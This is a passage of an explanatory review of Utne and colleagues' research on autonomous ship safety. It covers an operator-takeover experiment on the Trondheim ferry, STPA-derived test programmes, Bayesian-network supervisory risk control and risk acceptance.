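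In *Analysis of human errors in human-autonomy collaboration in autonomous ships operations* (2024), Cheng, Veitch and colleagues, including Utne, used this method to identify seven errors an operator could make when taking over an autonomous ferry, then measured five of them in a simulator experiment. The 32 participants were 16 licensed navigators and 16 people who regularly played computer games. They supervised a virtual copy of milliAmpere2, an NTNU passenger ferry built to cross a canal in Trondheim. When a boat came within 40 metres, the ferry stopped by itself to let the boat pass, which left the ferry in the path of a second boat. The participant had to notice this, switch to manual control and steer clear.

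Participants had either 20 or 60 seconds between the start of the hazard and a potential collision. With 60 seconds, they always took over in time. With 20 seconds, all of them did so if they were supervising one ferry and received a warning. The share fell to 75% if they received no warning, or if they had three ferries and heavier traffic to watch. With three ferries and no warning, nobody took over in time. In total, ten sessions ended in a collision before the participant had taken control, and three ended in a collision afterwards.

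Some takeovers happened in time but were still inadequate. Cheng and colleagues called a takeover adequate only if the ferry was still further from both boats than the combined length of the ferry and a boat, about 15 metres. They put their data into a Bayesian network, a graph of causes and effects with probabilities attached. In this model, the probability of an adequate takeover is 69% with 60 seconds available and 20% with 20 seconds. Rødseth and Wennersberg had thought that an operator on shore would very likely need less than a minute to take control safely. The experiment suggests that this is too optimistic for some operators, at least in a busy canal.

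The navigators did not perform significantly better than the gamers. Waiting 30 minutes for the hazard instead of 5 did not significantly affect how fast participants took over, but it did affect how close the boats were at takeover. Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024), in *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, also found no advantage for either group and only minor effects of the waiting time on performance. Performance was worse with three vessels, little time or no decision support. The two papers share several authors and probably much of their data, so they should not count as independent confirmation of each other.

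The experiment shows that people take over too late under conditions that a designer can change, and it gives a rough estimate of the time they need. An analyst could use such an estimate for *TMR* in a safety constraint, though preferably one measured on the vessel in question. The experiment did not test STPA or the 2020 method, and Cheng and colleagues warn that the data set is small and the simulated canal simplified. They measured only the switch from automatic to manual control, so there is no comparable estimate for returning control to the automatic system.

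## How can the results be used to test a ship and guide it at sea?

An STPA produces a list of loss scenarios and safety constraints, and someone then has to show that a particular ship meets the constraints. *Safety Verification for Autonomous Ships*, by Rokseth, Haugen and Utne, describes how to turn the list into a programme of tests. The group had already used STPA to write test objectives for dynamically positioned vessels, and the new method adds pass criteria and instructions for each test.

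### From loss scenarios to sea trials

After the STPA, engineers take one loss scenario and name its key variables, the quantities that show whether it has occurred. They use these to write an objective and an acceptance criterion. They then choose activities, such as a document review, a simulation or a sea trial, and specify how to set up and run each one.

In the worked example, a ship follows a route of waypoints, and an operator on shore can change the route or steer with a joystick, depending on the mode. One unsafe control action is to send the ship a route on which a loss of manoeuvrability would bring it too close to an obstacle. The operator might do this if they overestimate how well the ship could manoeuvre after its worst single failure, such as losing a whole section of its electrical system. Rokseth and colleagues therefore require the ship to have an online consequence analysis,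 a program that continually calculates what that failure would do on the current route. Dynamically positioned vessels already have something similar, which warns the operator when the vessel could no longer hold its position after such a failure.

The hazard analysis thus added a component to the design that can itself go wrong. The researchers included it in the control structure and repeated the STPA. They found 28 loss scenarios in which the program approves an unsafe route and developed tests for two of them.

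In the first, the program underestimates how much power or thrust a failure would take away. To pass, its estimate must never be smaller than the real loss. An expert first checks the documentation for missing factors and doubtful assumptions. Engineers then run each candidate failure in a detailed simulator, because some failures would be impossible or dangerous to trigger on a real ship. Finally, they check the simulator at sea. While the ship sails in a straight line at a fixed speed, they trigger a failure and record the maximum output of each remaining thruster or other actuator. They then compare the results with a simulation of the same event.

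This criterion catches only predictions that are too optimistic. A program that always predicted a complete blackout would pass, and operators would soon learn to ignore it. Neither of the two worked scenarios sets a limit on false alarms. The sea trial also allows a "reasonably small" difference between ship and simulator, without specifying a number.

In the second scenario, the shore centre sends a new route while the ship is in a mode that does not accept routes from shore, so the autopilot rejects it. The simulated autopilot inside the consequence analysis accepts it, and the analysis then approves a route that the ship is not following. To test for this, the operator uploads a route while the ship sails under autonomous control, and the testers check that both autopilots hold the same route afterwards. A designer could remove the problem by making the simulation read its route directly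 from the real autopilot.

Rokseth and colleagues also list a handover hazard. The operator may receive a fallback instruction to take manual control while the ship is in the middle of avoiding a collision, with no time to find a safe way out. The researchers did not develop a test for this hazard, but the ferry experiment in Trondheim comes close to one, though it had a different purpose.

Utne and her co-authors want this work to start early in the design. Testers can trigger failures on a finished ship only if someone has built in a way to do so, and adding one later is probably harder. A developer who knows what a reviewer will look for can also record which factors the program leaves out and why.

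### From a hazard to a network of causes

Even thorough testing covers only some of the combinations of weather, traffic and equipment that a ship will meet. Utne and colleagues (2020) therefore proposed supervisory risk control, in which the ship keeps assessing its risk during the voyage and acts on the result. The operator manages the risk at low levels of autonomy and the control system manages it at high levels, so this responsibility moves between them on a ship whose level changes during the voyage.

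Their framework converts the results of an STPA into a Bayesian network, the kind of graph that Cheng and colleagues built from the ferry data. Each node has a few possible states. If arrows lead to a node from its causes, it needs a table giving the probability of each of its states for every combination of its causes' states. The software recalculates the probabilities when new sensor data arrives.

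The case is an unmanned ship with a supervisor on shore. The accident to avoid is a collision with an obstacle, and the hazard is that the ship does not keep a safe distance. The analysts list eight variables that the guidance system has to represent correctly to update the route safely, including each obstacle's type, position, speed and likely next move. They find four unsafe control actions and examine one further, in which the guidance system issues a route that would bring an obstacle inside the safe distance if the ship followed it.

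Seven scenarios could lead to this. Each one becomes a high-level risk influencing factor in the network, and its causes become input factors.

| Scenario | High-level factor | Number of states | Input factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. An obstacle behaves unexpectedly | Prediction of its intention | 3 | Its type, signals, technical condition and manoeuvrability; traffic density; type of traffic situation |
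| 2. The ship's own position or movement is wrongly estimated | Estimate of own state | 3 | Reliability of the navigation function; weather |
| 3. An obstacle's position or movement is wrongly estimated | Estimate of obstacle's state | 3 | Weather; visibility; reliability of tracking |
| 4. An obstacle is wrongly classified | Classification | 3 | Visibility; reliability of classification; obstacle type |
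| 5. One of several obstacles goes undetected | Detection time | 3 | Reliability of detection; traffic density; speed of ship and obstacle |
| 6. No safe route remains | Feasible options | 2 | Traffic density; narrow waters; own manoeuvrability; weather |
| 7. The ship cannot turn as sharply as the route requires | Ability to follow the route | 3 | Own speed and manoeuvrability; weather; minimum turning radius of the route |

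In the paper's example of the fourth scenario, the software classifies an iceberg as a cargo ship. The international collision regulations require ships to give way in certain situations, so the guidance system may predict that the supposed cargo ship will turn. The iceberg keeps drifting, and the new route takes the ship too close to it.

In the network, poor visibility and an unreliable classification function raise the probability of a wrong classification. This raises the probability of a wrong prediction, then of an unsafe route, and finally of the hazard. Some invented figures show the first part of the chain. Suppose that the software misclassifies 2% of obstacles in clear weather and 20% in fog, and that its prediction is wrong half the time after a misclassification but only 5% of the time otherwise. The probability of a wrong prediction is then

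*0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.05 ≈ 0.06* in clear weather and

*0.20 × 0.5 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.14* in fog.

The estimated risk rises as soon as fog sets in, even if neither the software nor the supervisor has detected a mistake about any particular obstacle. This allows the ship to slow down or keep a greater distance in time.

The network's suggested states for obstacle type are cargo, offshore, fishing, passenger, yacht and stationary. None of these covers the iceberg in the example, so someone would have to add a state for drifting ice.

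### How the arrows affect the work

Utne and colleagues first draw an arrow from each of the seven high-level factors to the unsafe control action. They then redirect two of the arrows, those from wrong classification of an obstacle and wrong estimation of its movement, to the prediction of the obstacle's behaviour instead, because these errors lead to an unsafe route only by making that prediction wrong.

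The paper gives no totals, but they follow from the numbers of states in the table. With seven direct causes, the table for the unsafe control action has

*3⁶ × 2 = 1,458*

combinations, and somebody has to supply a probability for each. With five direct causes, it has

*3⁴ × 2 = 162*.

The change moves some of the work to the prediction node, which now has two more causes with three states each, so its table becomes nine times as large. If all six of its input factors also link directly to it, that table grows from 972 combinations to 8,748, and the change makes the whole network larger. But the paper also describes an obstacle's manoeuvrability as an effect of its type and technical condition. If those two factors affect the prediction only through manoeuvrability, the prediction table grows from 54 combinations to 486, and the two tables together shrink from 1,512 to 648.

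The better reason for redirecting the arrows is that they then show which cause acts through which. An expert can estimate how often a misclassified obstacle behaves unexpectedly, but hardly anyone could estimate the probability of an unsafe route for each of 1,458 combinations of seven factors. The STPA helps because its scenarios already describe these causal links. Utne and colleagues write that analysts otherwise have no well-defined way to structure such a network. There are also hardly any accident reports on autonomous ships to learn from.

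### Steering by estimated risk

Utne and colleagues suggest two ways to use the network at sea. The first is to estimate the present risk from current measurements and let the controller weigh it against factors such as fuel use and delay. The second is to predict future risk. The software simulates the ship along several possible routes, running the risk model alongside each simulation, and then chooses a route. This approach, called model predictive control, is already common in industry.

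In its simplest form, either use means choosing the action *u* for which

*C(u) + w · R(u)*

is smallest, where *C* is the cost in fuel and time, *R* is the estimated risk and *w* is the weight given to risk. The formula is a simplification, but it shows where the difficulty lies. With a small *w*, the ship cuts corners to save fuel, and with a very large one it may never leave port. Utne and colleagues call defining such a function "a major challenge".

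They also suggest that the ship could use its estimates to select the right level of autonomy for the conditions. In their case, the level is 1 if the guidance system only relays the operator's commands. If the operator gives just a destination and the system plans the route, the level is 4, or 3 if the operator has to approve the plan. (Approval sounds more like "management by consent", which is level 2 on their own scale.)

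A ship that selects its own level of autonomy also starts its own transitions between levels, and each transition can be unsafe in the ways that the group's other 2020 paper describes. If the ship calls the operator only when the estimated risk is high, there may be too little time left for a takeover, as in the ferry experiment. The ship would have to predict the risk further ahead, which favours the second use of the network over the first. The supervisory control paper does not analyse these transitions.

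### What the 2020 framework left open

Utne and colleagues acknowledge that STPA gave them no way to rank control actions, so analysts had to decide which ones to study in detail. Other researchers had worked on the problem without reaching a firm recommendation. The closest later work in NTNU's list of Utne's publications seems to be a risk classification of software failures by Gomola, Kristensen and Utne (2025), but software failures are only some of the causes that an STPA covers. Ranking matters more when an analyst wants to build a network, because every unsafe control action needs its own set of nodes and tables. The collision case covers one of four unsafe control actions, for one responsibility of one controller.

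The paper also leaves the probability tables empty, and suggests filling them from sensor data, historical records and expert judgement. Later studies moved from the structure of the network towards working controllers. Johansen and Utne (2022) connected STPA and Bayesian networks to a ship's control system, with risk as one of the quantities that guide it. Blindheim, Johansen and Utne (2023), in *Risk-based supervisory control for autonomous ship navigation*, proposed a way to turn a qualitative risk analysis into a numerical optimisation problem for navigation, of the kind sketched above. (The two Johansens are different people.) Thieme, Rokseth and Utne (2023), in *Risk-informed control systems for improved operational performance and decision-making*, described how to integrate risk analysis with control systems for vehicles on land, in the air and at sea.

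The network's risk estimate also depends on the quality of its input. If a faulty sensor wrongly indicates good visibility, the estimate will be too low. Utne's doctoral student Ruochen Yang (not the Xue Yang who led the work on transitions) addressed such uncertain evidence in *Methods and models for analyzing and controlling the safety in operations* (2023). The thesis proposes a general framework for online risk models and a two-level strategy for building a supervisory risk controller on top of such a model. It also identifies hazards for an AUV working under sea ice, where a vehicle in trouble cannot simply surface.

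Utne and colleagues aimed to demonstrate the link between the two methods. They did not validate the model or carry out a sensitivity analysis, which would show how much the result depends on each input. Thomas Johansen, Blindheim and others, including Utne, published *Development and testing of a risk-based control system for autonomous ships* in 2023. In 2025, Kristensen, Guedes Maidana, Utne and Bremnes compared measures of risk in simulations and in trials with an uncrewed surface vehicle in the Trondheimsfjord. The choice of measure affected the vehicle's planned path. Two ships with the same sensors and the same hazard analysis could therefore behave differently if their designers defined risk differently. Like the field campaigns with the solar-powered vehicle, these trials provide little evidence about rare accidents.

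Deciding how much risk a ship may accept while sailing is the hardest part. Utne and colleagues cite IMO criteria for new ships, which set the acceptable risk of death at one in 10,000 a year for crew and one in 100,000 a year for passengers and third parties. These yearly limits are of little use to a controller. Spread evenly over the year, the limit for passengers and third parties is about one in 900 million per hour. If a ship had to stay below that every hour, it might never be allowed into a busy harbour. But a ship could meet the yearly limit and still take the whole year's acceptable risk in one dangerous passage.

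The paper considers other measures, such as the reliability of the main safety functions, and suggests starting from the STPA's safety constraints. A controller can act on a constraint such as "keep a safe distance from obstacles" once someone has specified the distance, but that choice still requires a judgement about acceptable risk. The UNLOCK project (2018–2023) dealt with risk acceptance, among other topics, according to *IMT*, the web page of NTNU's marine risk group.

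In *A Systematic Review of Risk Metrics for AI and Autonomous Systems*, Utne (2025) still calls it a challenge to measure risk in a way that represents safety properly and that a control system can use, for example to plan a path. She writes that the measures need to combine place and time, cover both momentary and long-term risk, and account for uncertainty. The human supervisor also needs information about the risks.

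The group's recent titles show the work extending to new subjects. Johansen and Utne wrote about collaboration between people and autonomous ships under supervisory risk control (2024), which brings the supervisor back into a scheme that had concentrated on the ship. Rothmund and colleagues, including Utne, applied supervisory risk control to industrial inspection by drone (2025). Utne, Tor Arne Johansen and Sørensen wrote *Towards Risk-Based Rationality in Autonomous Systems and Operations* (2025), and Lee, Utne and Kim wrote about the gaps in risk awareness between safety science and AI (2026). Someone must still decide what level of risk is acceptable, and a ship that can learn is harder to test. Utne and colleagues warned in 2020 that nobody can simulate everything such a ship might meet or always predict how it will behave.

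### Utne's public case and the BREACH project

Utne has also argued for risk-aware vessels outside the research journals. *Autonomous vessels need to be more afraid of dying* (2024), an article she co-wrote in Norwegian SciTech News, discusses the collision of the Norwegian frigate Helge Ingstad with a tanker near Bergen in November 2018. When the tanker radioed to ask for a change of course, the frigate's officer of the watch did not understand that the tanker was moving. According to the article, AI could probably have improved understanding of the situation by providing more information about the surroundings. Utne served as an operations officer on two Norwegian frigates in the 1990s, according to her *Curriculum Vitae*.

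The officer's mistake resembles the software's in the iceberg example, because in both cases the controller is wrong about what an obstacle is doing. A risk model might have helped by giving a warning, but only if the model had received the right information and the officer had believed the warning.

Utne therefore says in Norwegian SciTech News' *NOK 29 million to make robots smarter* (2024) that robots should assess risk and that operators should have access to the assessments, so that they know what the robots are "thinking". The article reports a grant of 29 million kroner from the European Research Council for her project BREACH, to pay for four doctoral students and two postdoctoral researchers. The project started on 1 December 2025 and runs to the end of 2029, according to NTNU's *ERC Advanced Grant BREACH*.

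Utne's project aims to develop a framework of quantitative risk models that cover hardware, software, people and the environment, and that support both the autonomous system and its supervisor. According to Utne's project description in CORDIS's *A human-like perception system for marine applications*, "a few preliminary concepts" link risk models to control algorithms and AI, but no fundamental framework of this kind exists yet. One of the doctoral students, supervised by Utne and Rokseth, is working on supervisory risk control together with verification. If a ship uses a risk model to steer, both the model and the ship will need to be tested.
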